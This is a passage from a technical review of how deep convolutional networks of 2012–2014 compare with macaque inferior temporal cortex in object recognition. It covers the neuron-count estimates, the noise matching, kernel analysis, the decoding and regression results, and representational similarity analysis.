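Majaj and colleagues used recordings from the same two monkeys to provide an estimate for the complete representation in IT. They first measured how accurately 104 people recognised objects in 64 tests. Some tests were easy, such as telling animals from other things, and others were hard, such as picking out one face among eight. The researchers then trained linear decoders on the IT recordings and gave the decoders the same tests.

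With about 100 sites, the decoders already did well and poorly on the same tests as people, but they were less accurate overall. Their accuracy rose steadily with more sites. The researchers extrapolated this trend and estimated that 529 IT sites, each averaged over all its repetitions, would match people's typical accuracy.

Two corrections turn this into a number of neurons. The first is needed because each multi-unit site pools the activity of several neurons. Using 16 well-isolated single neurons, the researchers found that matching the accuracy of multi-unit sites took about twice as many single neurons. The second is needed because a person in the experiment saw each image once, while the recordings were averaged over dozens of presentations. The researchers therefore treated every presentation as if it came from a different neuron, and found that about 60 single-presentation responses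 could replace one averaged site. Multiplying 529 sites by 2 and by 60 gives 63,480, which they round to about 60,000 neurons. That is about 0.6% of the roughly 10 million neurons thought to send signals from IT to other parts of the brain.

The estimate is rough because it extends a curve from 168 sites to 529 and then multiplies the result by 120. The factor of 2 rests on only 16 neurons, and Cadieu and colleagues' unselected single units suggest a factor nearer 5, which would raise the total to about 160,000. A decoder with 60,000 neurons would also need about 40 training images per object, and with fewer images it would need more neurons. Even if the true number were several times higher than the estimate, it would still be far below the number of neurons available.

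A sample of 80 sites is about 15% of the 529 that, by extrapolation from the curve, IT would need to reach human-level accuracy, so it is weak evidence of what all of IT can do. If the extrapolation is right, IT as a whole supports human-level accuracy, which the best networks of 2014 did not reach even with every feature and no added noise. A network could therefore match IT at 80 features each and still perform worse than the complete IT representation.

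### How the noise model works

After equalising the counts, Cadieu and colleagues measured how much the neural responses varied between repetitions and added a matching amount of random variation to the networks. The procedure has five steps.

1. They scale the recordings so that individual responses have a variance of 1 across all sites, images and repetitions. On this scale, 0 is a site's firing rate during a blank grey screen, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
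2. For each site and image, they calculate the mean response over repetitions and the spread around it. They then fit a straight line for each site, spread = *a* × mean + *b*, and average the values of *a* and *b* over the sites.
3. They estimate how much noise survives averaging. With *T* repetitions, the noise variance of an averaged response is (*a* × mean + *b*)² / *T*. They average this over all sites and images and subtract it from the total variance of the averaged responses. What remains is the estimated variance of the signal.
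4. They scale the network's features so that their variance equals that of the neural signal.
5. To each feature value *s* they add a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance (*a* × *s* + *b*)² / *T*.

Dividing by *T* in step 3 assumes that the errors in different repetitions are independent. Step 4 is necessary because the scale of a network's features is arbitrary. Without this step, multiplying every feature by 100 would make the same noise negligible.

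The noise depends on the response because neurons that fire more also vary more. The paper's text calls the fitted line a variance, as one would expect for roughly Poisson spike counts, but steps 3 and 5 square the line, which makes sense only if it is a standard deviation. The difference is small for the multi-unit data, because squaring barely changes values close to 1, but larger for the single units. The figures below follow the equations and treat the line as a standard deviation.

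| | Multi-unit sites | Single units |
|---|---|---|
| Slope *a* | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Intercept *b* | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Repetitions *T* | 47 | 6 |
| Noise variance added at a response of 0 | 0.018 | 0.084 |
| Noise variance added at a response of 1 | 0.024 | 0.36 |
| Noise variance added at a response of 2 | 0.031 | 0.83 |

For example, in the multi-unit comparison, a network feature with a value of 1 receives noise with a variance of (0.14 + 0.92)² / 47, or 0.024. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.15, so the noisy value lies between 0.85 and 1.15 about two thirds of the time. In the single-unit comparison, the standard deviation is 0.6, so the noisy value is often below 0.4 or above 1.6.

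The researchers ran the procedure ten times with new random numbers to see how much the scores depended on them. They added no noise to the V4 recordings, which had the same number of repetitions as the IT recordings and were already about as noisy. Sampling and noise together lowered the networks' highest kernel analysis score from above 0.5 to no more than 0.35.

### Why the single-unit comparison is much noisier

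Most of the difference between the two columns comes from the number of repetitions. If a single presentation were equally noisy in both kinds of recording, averaging six presentations would leave about 7.8 times (47/6) as much noise variance as averaging 47, and a noise standard deviation 2.8 times as large.

The noise in a single presentation also differs between single units and multi-unit sites. According to the fitted lines, the two are equally noisy at a response of about 0.34, so the ratio there is 7.8. At a response of 0, single units are less noisy and the ratio is 4.7. At a response of 1, the ratio is 15, because single-unit noise grows much faster with the response. A likely reason is that a multi-unit site records many spikes even when the screen is blank, so the extra spikes evoked by an image increase the total, and therefore its variance, by a smaller proportion.

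Picking the 40 most consistent units did not in itself give IT less noise than the networks. The researchers took the noise model from the single-unit recordings too, so the networks had the same signal-to-noise ratio, on average, as the recordings they were compared with. The selection could still favour IT if consistent neurons are also better at separating categories, since the researchers did not select the network features in a similar way.

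### Where the noise model is only approximate

The matching holds for the average over a whole representation, but the noise can affect individual features very differently because step 4 uses a single scale for all of a network's features. In the multi-unit comparison, the added noise has a standard deviation of roughly 0.13 to 0.18. This is small compared with the variation of a feature that varies by 0.5 from image to image, but about three times that of a feature that varies by 0.05. A network that carries category information in many features with small variations would therefore lose more of it than one that carries it in a few features with large variations. The noise affects the IT sites more evenly, because the researchers had divided each site's responses by that site's own standard deviation.

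Step 4 also fixes how widely the features vary but not their average value. Because the noise grows with the value, a network with higher average values receives more noise. In the multi-unit model the noise grows slowly, so the effect is small. In the single-unit model, moving a feature from 0 to 1 doubles the standard deviation of its noise. Cadieu and colleagues confirmed that the total variance of the noisy features was close to that of the recordings, which makes a large mismatch unlikely.

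A more basic simplification is that the study adds independent noise to each feature, whereas noise in cortex is partly shared. For instance, many neurons change their firing together when an animal becomes more or less alert.

Noise shared between features can obscure a signal far more than independent noise. Suppose 80 features all carry the same signal, each with a noise variance of 1. If the noise is independent, the average of the features has a noise variance of 0.0125. If the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of features, the average has a noise variance of 0.11, about nine times as much. Adding more features with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.1.

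Shared noise can also do less damage. Suppose one neuron responds more to cars and another more to faces, and a decoder subtracts one response from the other. Noise that raises both responses equally then cancels out. Whether shared noise helps or harms decoding depends on whether it shifts responses in the same direction as a change of category does.

Majaj and colleagues tested how much shared noise mattered in their data. Because they had recorded from many sites at once, they could build artificial presentations by combining different sites' responses from different showings of the same image. This keeps the noise at each site but removes any correlation in noise between sites. Decoders trained on the shuffled and unshuffled responses predicted equally well which tests people find easy and hard. This result concerns the pattern of accuracy over the 64 tests, and shared noise could still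 affect the level of accuracy. The researchers list it as something that might alter their estimate of 60,000 neurons.

### The check on real recordings

Cadieu and colleagues also tested the noise model on the IT recordings. They first measured how the recordings' score fell as they averaged fewer repetitions. They then treated the fully averaged recordings as a network's features and added artificial noise for the same numbers of repetitions. If the model imitated real noise perfectly, the two scores should have fallen in roughly the same way.

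The artificial noise lowered the score more than real neural noise did, in both the multi-unit and the single-unit recordings. The researchers conclude that their procedure is conservative, meaning that it penalises the networks more than real noise would.

Part of the gap comes from the test itself, which adds artificial noise to fully averaged recordings that already contain some real noise. When the noise model is set to 47 repetitions for the multi-unit recordings, or six for the single units, the recordings end up with about twice the noise they should have. With few repetitions the excess is small, about 2% for the multi-unit recordings at one repetition. The artificial noise still caused the steeper decline when the researchers compared scores relative to the maximum, so this double counting probably does not explain the whole gap.

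The penalty may also arise because the artificial noise is independent across features. Independent noise disturbs every combination of features, while shared noise is concentrated in a few, which a decoder can give little weight if they don't carry information about the category. The check can't confirm this because it measures only the overall effect on the score. It also used IT recordings, so the penalty could differ in size for a network whose features vary in another way.

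A network that matches IT despite the excess noise has probably not been tested too leniently, while one that falls slightly short may do so because of that noise.

### Forty-seven presentations and a single glance

Averaging over 47 presentations gives the IT sites a much cleaner signal than a single presentation does. If the average multi-unit response is close to 0 on the scaled axis, the fitted coefficients imply that noise accounts for about 0.85 of the total variance of 1 in a single presentation, which leaves about 0.15 for the signal. The noise variance is then nearly six times the signal variance. Averaging over 47 presentations reduces the noise variance to 0.018, so the signal variance is about eight times the noise variance.

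The networks' features also get noise matched to 47 repetitions, so averaging the neural responses over 47 presentations doesn't in itself make the comparison unfair. It does affect how the score relates to what an animal can see. A monkey's brain can't wait for 47 presentations, but it can combine many neurons with similar preferences. The factor of 60 in Majaj and colleagues' estimate rests on this assumption, under which one averaged site represents a group of neurons that respond at the same moment.

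The substitution works well only if the neurons' noise is mostly independent. A change in alertness that affects the whole group during one glance will not average out over even a very large group, but it will largely average out over 47 presentations spread across several weeks. The more noise the neurons share in this way, the more the averaged recordings overstate what the rest of the brain could read from them in a single glance.

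The single-unit comparison uses six presentations, so it is closer to a single glance, but it also changes the kind of recording and halves the number of features. A network that matches IT at one noise level may not match it at another, because noise reduces accuracy most where the differences between categories are small.

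## The 2014 result: which networks matched IT

With feature counts and noise equalised, one deep network separated the seven categories as well as the multi-unit recordings from IT did, and two networks scored higher than the single-unit recordings. The older models scored near chance. These scores come from kernel analysis, a less familiar measure than percent correct, and are the basis for the word "rival" in the title of Cadieu and colleagues' paper.

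### The three networks

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network of five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 650,000 units and 60 million parameters. The averaged predictions of seven such networks won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from their top five predictions for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Cadieu and colleagues tested a single network, of the kind that was first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs and had an error rate of 16.6%.

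Zeiler and Fergus started from the same design and looked at what its early layers had learned. The first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between, and the large steps between filter positions caused distortions in the second layer. They shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the step from four pixels to two. Their network had an error rate of 16.5%, as good as that of the network trained on all of ImageNet, although theirs was trained on less than a tenth as many photographs.

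HMO came from DiCarlo's own group. In *Hierarchical Modular Optimization of Convolutional Networks Achieves Representations Similar to Macaque IT*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2013) present it as a development of an old hypothesis that the ventral stream is a series of stages optimised for recognising objects. The automatic search behind HMO gives extra weight to images that the designs chosen so far get wrong. HMO learned from rendered scenes. It supplied 1,250 features per image, while the other two networks supplied 4,096 each.

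Nobody used the 1,960 test images to develop any of the three.

### Why one fixed classifier can mislead

The obvious way to compare representations is to train the same type of classifier on each and see which is more accurate. Cadieu and colleagues objected in 2013 that the result depends on the number and choice of training images.

The toy representations X and Y differ only in how much an irrelevant feature varies. With one training image per category, the classifier succeeded on X and failed on Y, but with enough images it would be perfect on both. The measured difference between X and Y therefore depends on the number of training images, even though the representations stay the same.

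The classifier's flexibility matters too. With plenty of training images, a very flexible classifier can find a highly curved boundary between categories that are still badly tangled. Its accuracy then reflects how well the classifier separates the categories, when the test was meant to measure how well IT or the network had already separated them.

### How kernel analysis works

Grégoire Montavon, Mikio Braun and Klaus-Robert Müller introduced kernel analysis in 2011 to study how representations change across a network's layers. It tests whether the answer to a task lies in the representation's leading components, the directions in which its images differ most, as *Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2012) explains. According to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Montavon and colleagues found that deeper layers needed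 fewer components to perform well.

Cadieu and colleagues adapted the method for the 2014 study. Their version has five steps.

1. Measure the similarity of every pair of images with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²), where *d* is the distance between the two images in the representation and *σ* sets how quickly similarity fades. It is 1 for images with identical features, 0.61 for images at a distance of *σ*, and 0.01 at 3*σ*. The results fill a table *K* with one row and one column per image.
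2. Turn each category into numbers. To separate cars from everything else, give each image a target value, scaled so that a rule that always predicts 0 scores 0. With seven equally large categories, targets of 2.45 for cars and −0.41 for all other images would do.
3. Fit a prediction rule by ridge regression. The rule predicts an image's value from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. The weights are (*K* + *λI*)⁻¹*y*, where *y* is the list of targets and *I* is the identity matrix. The number *λ* sets the penalty for complexity: the larger it is, the simpler the rule.
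4. Calculate the leave-one-out error, which is the error the rule would make on each image if the fit had excluded that image. A shortcut avoids refitting: divide the image's weight by the corresponding diagonal entry of (*K* + *λI*)⁻¹. Square these errors, average them over images and categories, and subtract the result from 1. This gives the precision, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect predictions.
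5. Repeat for 56 values of *λ* from 1,000 down to 0.0001, and plot precision against complexity, defined as 1/*λ*. The area under the curve summarises it in one number.

For each *λ*, the researchers tried 32 values of *σ*, from a tenth of the median distance between images to ten times that distance, and kept the best. Because this range scales with the median distance, multiplying all of a network's features by 100 doesn't change the result. Choosing the best *σ* also explains why the curves level off at high complexity instead of falling as the rule begins to overfit the training images. The researchers ran the whole analysis on ten random selections of the images, each 80% the size of the full set.

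We can see the effect of *λ* by splitting *K* into separate patterns of variation across the images, each with a size *μ*. The rule reproduces a fraction *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) of the part of the target that lies along each pattern. With *λ* = 10, it reproduces 90% of the part along a pattern of size 90 but only 1% of the part along a pattern of size 0.1. A representation can therefore score well at low complexity only if category is one of the main ways the images differ within it.

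Kernel analysis distinguishes X from Y. At a complexity of 1, X's precision is 0.67 and Y's is 0. Y needs a complexity of about 100 to reach 0.67. At a complexity of 10,000, both have a precision above 0.99.

Precision is also a stricter measure than the share of correct answers, because predicted values must be close to their targets. At a complexity of 1, the rule for X puts all four left-out images on the correct side of the boundary, but the precision is only 0.67. Cadieu and colleagues chose squared error partly because a representation then scores higher when members of a category are closer together and different categories are farther apart, even if a classifier could already separate them.

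The 2013 benchmark had a different scale because it fitted and tested the rule on the same images. Any representation then reached a perfect score once the rule was complex enough. For a representation unrelated to category, the score would rise from 0 to 1 in a roughly straight line as the rule became more complex, with an area of 0.5 under the line. This is probably why the V1-like model scored 0.52 on the hardest images in 2013 and close to 0 in 2014.

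### Simple rules and few examples

A complex rule has more ways to fit the training images by accident, so it needs more training images before it works on new ones. An animal that learns to recognise a new kind of object from a few encounters can't rely on such a rule. High precision at low complexity suggests that a few examples will be enough to learn the rule.

Zeiler and Fergus had found something similar when they retrained their network's final layer on Caltech-256. With six training photographs per category, the network beat the leading earlier method, which had used 60 per category.

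The 2014 study did not vary the number of training images in this way. Cadieu and colleagues instead infer from the low-complexity end of the curves that the two ImageNet networks would do about as well as IT with few examples. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on theory about simple rules, not a direct test.

### The matched scores

Sampling and added noise reduced the networks' best precision from above 0.5 to at most 0.35 in the multi-unit comparison. The table shows how the networks compared with IT after these adjustments.

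| Representation | Against 80 multi-unit IT sites | Against 40 single IT units |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's network | Level | Higher |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues' network | Lower | Slightly higher |
| HMO | Lower | Lower |
| HMAX, V2-like and V1-like models | Near chance | Near chance |

Zeiler and Fergus's network matched the multi-unit sites over the whole range of complexity, so the tie does not depend on a particular choice of *λ*. The ranking of the representations also stayed the same with 10 to 160 sites or features. In the single-unit comparison, Krizhevsky and colleagues' network performed about as well as IT with few units and slightly better as the number grew. All three deep networks outperformed V4 in both comparisons.

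In 2013, Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, with all its features and no noise, scored slightly above IT on images of this difficulty. In 2014, with matching, it scored below the multi-unit sites. The kernel analysis had also changed, so the two results don't isolate the effect of matching, but Cadieu and colleagues describe that effect as "dramatic" and suspect that earlier comparisons without it were misleading.

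### The check with a linear classifier

Cadieu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a linear support vector machine, a standard method for fitting a weighted sum and a threshold. For each of ten random splits, they trained it on 1,568 images and tested it on the other 392. They chose the penalty on large weights using only the training images. Chance accuracy was 14.3%.

As in the kernel analysis, Zeiler and Fergus's network was the only one to match the multi-unit sites, and the single-unit results were nearly identical to the earlier ones. The tie therefore doesn't depend on curved boundaries or on the unusual scoring.

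However, both methods share the weakness of holding out individual images rather than whole objects. Each of the 49 objects appears in 40 images, so a typical split puts about 32 pictures of a given car in the training set and the other eight in the test set. In the leave-one-out analysis, most other pictures of the same car are available for the fit. A representation could therefore do well by recognising the 49 familiar objects in new positions and poses, without placing an unfamiliar car near the others. This applies equally to the brain and the networks, so it does not obviously favour either, but it means the tie concerns new views of known objects more than new members of a category.

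### Why the type of recording changes the verdict

Two of the three networks beat IT when each IT feature is a single neuron, but none does when each feature is a multi-unit site.

Part of the reason is that a multi-unit site, which pools several neurons, predicts category better than a single unit does, even with the same number of presentations. The multi-unit test compares 80 network features with 80 sites, which contain several hundred neurons, while the single-unit test compares 40 features with 40 neurons.

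There are reasons to prefer the multi-unit result, although the single-unit result looks fairer if we count neurons. Cadieu and colleagues point out that neurons receiving signals from IT might average over neighbouring cells, in which case a multi-unit site would be closer to what the rest of the brain uses. A network unit is also not the natural counterpart of one neuron. The layer they sampled has 4,096 units, while roughly 10 million neurons are thought to carry signals out of IT, about 2,400 for every unit. If both populations carried the same total information, each unit might well carry more of it than each neuron, which would make it less impressive for 40 units to beat 40 neurons.

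The multi-unit tie is harder to interpret because only Zeiler and Fergus's features were averaged over ten crops and mirror images of each picture. When both teams averaged predictions over ten crops on ImageNet, their networks' five-guess error rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that dropping the averaging raised the share of wrong first guesses from 37.5% to 39.0%. Some of the gap between the two networks in the 2014 study may therefore come from averaging over crops.

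The IT recordings had a partial equivalent of averaging over crops. The monkeys' gaze could stray up to 2 degrees from the central dot while they viewed pictures 8 degrees across, so an average over 47 presentations mixes slightly different positions on the retina, though not mirror images. Running Krizhevsky and colleagues' network with ten crops, or Zeiler and Fergus's with one, would have shown how much averaging over crops matters.

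### From equal decoding to "rivals IT"

The scores alone do not establish that a network rivals IT. The argument also needs several premises:

1. Spike counts from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appears contain what the rest of the brain uses from IT to recognise objects.
2. The recorded sites represent IT fairly, and the sampled features represent the network's layer fairly.
3. Once feature counts and noise are equal, limits of measurement favour neither side.
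4. The accuracy of simple prediction rules shows how useful a representation is for recognising objects.
5. Under these conditions, the best network's features predict the seven categories as well as IT sites do.
6. Therefore, the network's representation is as good as IT's for this task.

The premise about spike counts has independent support. Najib Majaj, a member of the group, presented a comparison with human performance in 2012, and *The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting* records that populations of IT neurons matched the human data while V4 neurons did not. The published version, by Majaj and colleagues, used the same kind of spike counts, which shows that the counts contain enough information to reproduce which tests people find hard. They may not contain all the information in IT, however. Activity after 170 milliseconds might add some, which would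 raise IT's score but not the networks' scores.

The comparison may have underestimated IT for other reasons too. The electrodes sat in small grids and sampled only a few patches of cortex, which Cadieu and colleagues thought in 2013 probably led them to underestimate IT. The monkeys were also only looking at a dot, not trying to recognize the objects. Earlier studies had found that performing a task changes the responses of single IT neurons only weakly, but in 2014 nobody had measured the effect on a whole population for this type of task.

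The animals had little or no real-world experience of some of the categories, while the ImageNet networks had trained on more than a million labelled photographs. Experience can change IT even in adults. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) examines such changes after monkeys trained on objects. A trained animal's IT might have set a higher standard for the networks to match, though passively viewing the same images dozens of times may already have changed IT somewhat.

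The overly harsh noise model has the opposite effect, and could explain why Krizhevsky and colleagues' network fell short of the multi-unit sites. The net effect of these errors is unclear, so small differences between a network and IT in either direction deserve little weight.

The largest extrapolation is from a sample of 80 features to a complete representation, because IT has far more unsampled features than the network does. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they had "many orders of magnitude to go" to match the human infero-temporal pathway. Statement 6 is therefore safer as a claim about features than about whole representations. A small random sample of features from the best network was as informative about category as a small sample of IT sites.

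The choice of task may also favour the networks. Their training rewarded them only for separating labelled categories. IT presumably serves other purposes, and some of the variation that counts as irrelevant here may help an animal tell similar objects apart or judge their three-dimensional shape. Seven categories are a small sample of what either system can recognise. Cadieu and colleagues did not know how the seven corresponded to ImageNet's 1,000, or how training on many unrelated categories affected the scores.

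Failing this test is much more informative than passing it. If a model's features can't separate cars from chairs under conditions where IT sites can, the model lacks something that IT has, however neurons should be counted. HMAX and the V1-like and V2-like models failed in this way. Before 2014, poor decoding was enough to rule out every brain-inspired model as an account of IT. The best deep networks could no longer be ruled out on those grounds.

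### People still did better

Participants in the 2014 study took the test online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw an image, waited half a second, and clicked on one of seven pictures to indicate the image's category. After screening out cheating, the researchers had 96,717 responses to images shown for 25 milliseconds to 2 seconds.

Even when people saw a picture for 2 seconds, they were right only 92.8% of the time. They typically made mistakes on objects shown from odd angles, such as the underside of a car, or cut off by the edge of the picture. At 100 milliseconds, they were right 85% of the time, still above the 77% that the 2014 networks reached without sampling or added noise. At 50 milliseconds, people reached 82% of their 2-second accuracy, or about 76%, which is close to the networks' accuracy.

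A tie with 80 noisy IT sites was therefore not human-level recognition, which networks have since reached on many tests.

Cadieu and colleagues calculated that Zeiler and Fergus's network took about 65 milliseconds to process each image on a graphics card, less than the time the monkeys saw each picture. But they estimated that the card used about 400 times as much power as a macaque's ventral stream.

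### What equal decoding leaves open about mechanism

Two systems can make category equally easy to read out after very different computations, and Cadieu and colleagues do not claim that the networks work like the primate visual system. Brain-inspired operations such as pooling are not enough to show that they do, since HMAX has them too and did not match IT. In the same study, the networks left part of IT's responses unexplained when the researchers predicted responses at individual sites or compared distances between objects.

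Even a closer match to brain activity would not settle the question. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans from human areas V1 to V4, without first training them to recognise objects. They report that the networks learned non-hierarchical representations, even though hierarchy seems to be the most obvious feature that deep networks and the ventral stream share.

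## Predicting IT responses and matching its geometry

The networks did less well when Cadieu and colleagues compared them with IT without using category labels. These comparisons tested how well the networks' features predicted each IT site's responses, and how closely the distances between objects in the networks' representations matched those in IT. The size of the shortfall depends on how much a researcher may adjust the features to fit the brain.

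### From network features to one recording site

To predict one IT site, Cadieu and colleagues split the images as they had for the linear classifier. They used the 1,568 training images to fit one weight per network feature, so that the weighted sum of the features came as close as possible to the site's averaged responses. They then applied the same weights to the test images and measured how much of the variation in the site's real responses the predictions explained. They did this for all 168 sites and reported the median.

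Ordinary regression would not work here because Zeiler and Fergus's network supplies 4,096 features, which means more weights than images. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit the 1,568 responses exactly, including the noise, and most of them would be useless on new images. Ridge regression, which kernel analysis also uses, picks one set by penalising large weights, so the prediction depends a little on many features instead of heavily on a few.

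Each site gets its own weights, so mapping this network to 168 sites takes 688,128 weights. The paper describes no feature sampling or added noise for this test, so it seems to have used all of each network's features. The careful matching used in the decoding comparison doesn't apply here.

### The noise ceiling

No model can predict noise, so a fair score excludes it. To do this, researchers usually estimate how much of a recording site's variation would recur if they repeated the whole experiment.

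When a site has many presentations of each image, an experimenter can split them into two groups, average the responses in each group, and correlate the two averages across images. If the correlation *r* is 0.6 and the noise in the two halves is independent, about 60% of the variance of each half's average is signal and 40% is noise. Averaging the two halves keeps the signal and halves the noise variance, from 40 parts to 20, so signal makes up 60 parts of 80, or 75%. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer: 2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75.

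This 0.75 is the noise ceiling, the share of variance that a perfect model would explain. Suppose a network's predictions correlate with the site's averaged responses at 0.6. The network then explains 0.6² = 0.36 of the total variance, which is 0.36 / 0.75 = 48% of the explainable variance.

Normalising the same data differently gives a different score. Dividing 0.36 by the uncorrected reliability of 0.6 gives 60%. Dividing the correlation of 0.6 by the highest correlation a perfect model could reach, √0.75 or about 0.87, gives 69%. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers normalise in the same way.

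The ceiling also doesn't account for the limits of the fit. A network with exactly the right features would still score below 100% if 1,568 images were too few to estimate the regression weights accurately, so the regression may cause some of any shortfall.

### Do better classifiers predict IT better?

Yamins and colleagues ran this kind of regression on thousands of networks, using the same 168 IT sites and a larger set of 5,760 images of 64 objects in eight categories. Each network had one to three layers with random filter weights. Their designs varied in 57 parameters, such as the number of layers, the activation thresholds and the type of pooling. The researchers picked 2,016 designs at random, found 2,043 by searching for high categorisation accuracy, and 1,876 by searching directly for good predictions of IT.

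Accuracy and IT prediction rose together in all three groups, with correlations of 0.55, 0.78 and 0.80. No single design parameter correlated with IT prediction nearly as well as accuracy did. The best networks from the accuracy search also predicted IT as well as the networks chosen for predicting IT, even though that search used no neural data. However, searching for IT prediction did not yield networks as accurate as those from the accuracy search.

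The researchers then tested HMO, their much more accurate four-layer network. The table shows the share of explainable variance each model explained at the median site.

| Model | IT | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| HMO, layer 1 | 4% | 8% |
| HMO, layer 2 | 21% | 48% |
| HMO, layer 3 | 36% | 52% |
| HMO, top layer | 48% | 33% |
| V1-like model | 16% | 11% |
| V2-like model | 26% | 34% |
| HMAX | 25% | 24% |
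| Perfect category labels | 15% | 8% |

HMO's top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice the share explained by the best older model. Its third layer was the best match for V4, so the layers follow the same order as the brain areas. Only the final weights were fitted to neural data.

The last row is a control, for which Yamins and colleagues ran the regression on the category labels themselves to test whether high accuracy is enough to predict IT well. The labels categorise perfectly by definition, yet they explained only 15% of the variance in IT, less than the V1-like model did. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't produce good predictions. Accuracy and IT prediction are correlated among hierarchical networks, probably because such a network can't become accurate without learning shape features that IT also responds to.

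### V4 predicts IT about as well as the networks do

In Cadieu and colleagues' regression, the two ImageNet-trained networks predicted IT responses better than HMO did. But Zeiler and Fergus's network, which had matched IT at decoding, left over 40% of the explainable variance unexplained.

The researchers also treated the 128 V4 sites like a network and used them to predict responses at the IT sites. V4 predicted these responses about as well as the deep networks did, which seems surprising at first because V4 was far worse than any of them at separating the categories.

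The low score for category labels explains much of this. Knowing an image's category exactly accounts for only about 15% of the explainable variation at a typical IT site, so most of the prediction score depends on something else, such as the object's size, position, outline or pose, or the background. V4 is IT's main input and could predict much of that variation even though category is hard to read out from it.

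Another possible explanation, from Cadieu and colleagues, is that some activity in V4 and IT rises and falls together for reasons unrelated to the image, because both areas are in the same brain. V4 sites could predict that shared activity, but no network could. The effect is probably modest, because V4 sites can share noise only with IT sites in the same monkey, and the signal variance in the averaged IT responses is about eight times the noise variance. Even if V4 predicted all of that noise, its score would rise by only about 12 percentage points.

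V4's score may understate how well it predicts IT. The V4 predictions used 128 noisy sites, and the noise ceiling corrects for noise in the IT sites but not in the V4 sites. The networks had far more features and no noise.

V4 and the networks also seem to explain partly different variation in IT responses. Across the 168 IT sites, the scores of the two ImageNet-trained networks correlated at 0.96, so both networks did well or poorly on the same sites. The correlation between V4's scores and those of Zeiler and Fergus's network was only 0.48. An obvious next step would have been to combine V4 and network features in one regression and see how much more they explained together. Cadieu and colleagues leave open what the unexplained variation is, and suggest looking for it by using other tasks, changing the images in other ways, or considering the timing of responses.

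### Equal accuracy without a linear relation

Two networks can give the same decoded categories even when the features of one cannot be linearly predicted from those of the other. Dong, Liu and Hu (2020) show this with an example in *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex*. A network chooses the label with the highest final output. Squaring every output while keeping its sign leaves the highest output highest, so the labels don't change. A second network that produces these new outputs therefore categorises exactly as the first does, but in general no weighted sum of the first network's features will reproduce the second's, because squaring is not linear.

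They also trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same photographs, but with different random starting weights. The networks in each pair were about equally accurate. With ten categories, one network's features explained between 63% and 88% of the variance in the other's, depending on the design. With a hundred categories, the range was 54% to 66%.

If two nearly identical networks explain only two thirds of each other's responses, a network that explains somewhat less than 60% of IT responses is not obviously a poor model. The comparison is loose, since Dong and colleagues used small networks and tiny photographs. A better comparison would be how well one monkey's IT sites predict another monkey's.

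Some researchers have looked for a measure that falls between the two tests. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares monkey recordings and networks image by image, using only the signals that help with a classification task. Predicting how IT responds to an object's position would not raise V4's score on this measure unless position helped with the task.

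### Distances between 49 objects

Representational similarity analysis compares tables of distances called representational dissimilarity matrices. Cadieu and colleagues built theirs by averaging each feature over the pictures of one object, which gives one list of numbers per object. The dissimilarity of two objects is 1 minus the correlation between their lists. It is 0 if the lists rise and fall together perfectly, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are opposite. The 49 objects make 1,176 pairs. To compare a network with IT, they ranked the pairs by dissimilarity in each and correlated the two rankings. They did this on a fifth of the images at a time, about eight pictures per object.

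To set a ceiling, they split the IT sites randomly into two halves and compared the halves' tables. The V1-like model, the V2-like model and HMAX fell far below it. HMO did about as well as V4. The two ImageNet-trained networks matched IT better than V4 did, but they still fell short of the ceiling by a gap that noise did not explain.

V4 did about as well as these two networks in the regression but worse than them here. A likely reason is that averaging over eight pictures of an object, such as a car, in random places and poses cancels out much of what depends on position or background, so what remains depends more on which object it is.

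The researchers then repeated the comparison, this time using a linear regression fitted to IT to predict the responses of all 168 IT sites from each network. They computed the distances from these predicted responses instead of the network's own features. The two ImageNet-trained networks now reached the ceiling, whereas their raw features had fallen short of it.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, the fitted version predicts the same sites whose distances it has to match, while one half of the IT sites has to match a different set of neurons. Second, agreement between two halves is a low standard for a model compared with all the sites, because a table from 168 sites is more reliable than one from 84. Yamins and colleagues raised their ceiling with the Spearman-Brown formula to allow for this, but Cadieu and colleagues describe no such correction.

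Yamins and colleagues had used the fitted version for HMO and found that it came close to their ceiling. In two harder tests, they fitted the weights on half the objects (32) or half the categories (four) and compared distances within the other half. The match remained good in both, so the weights generalized beyond the objects used to fit them. The team concluded that much of the variation HMO fails to predict at single sites may not matter for recognition. That may be right, but averaging over many views of an object would also hide any errors that do matter.

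### Thirty-seven models against human and monkey IT

In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) preferred to start without fitting a map from model features to brain responses. Some of their models had over a million features, and estimating a weight for each pair of feature and response would have required far more data than they had.

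The study used 96 colour photographs of isolated objects on a grey background. The human data came from four people scanned with functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The monkey data came from recordings of IT cells in two animals, for 92 of the photographs. The 37 model representations were 27 older or shallower ones, a combination of those 27, the eight layers of a network designed by Krizhevsky and colleagues, and a version of that network fitted to human IT.

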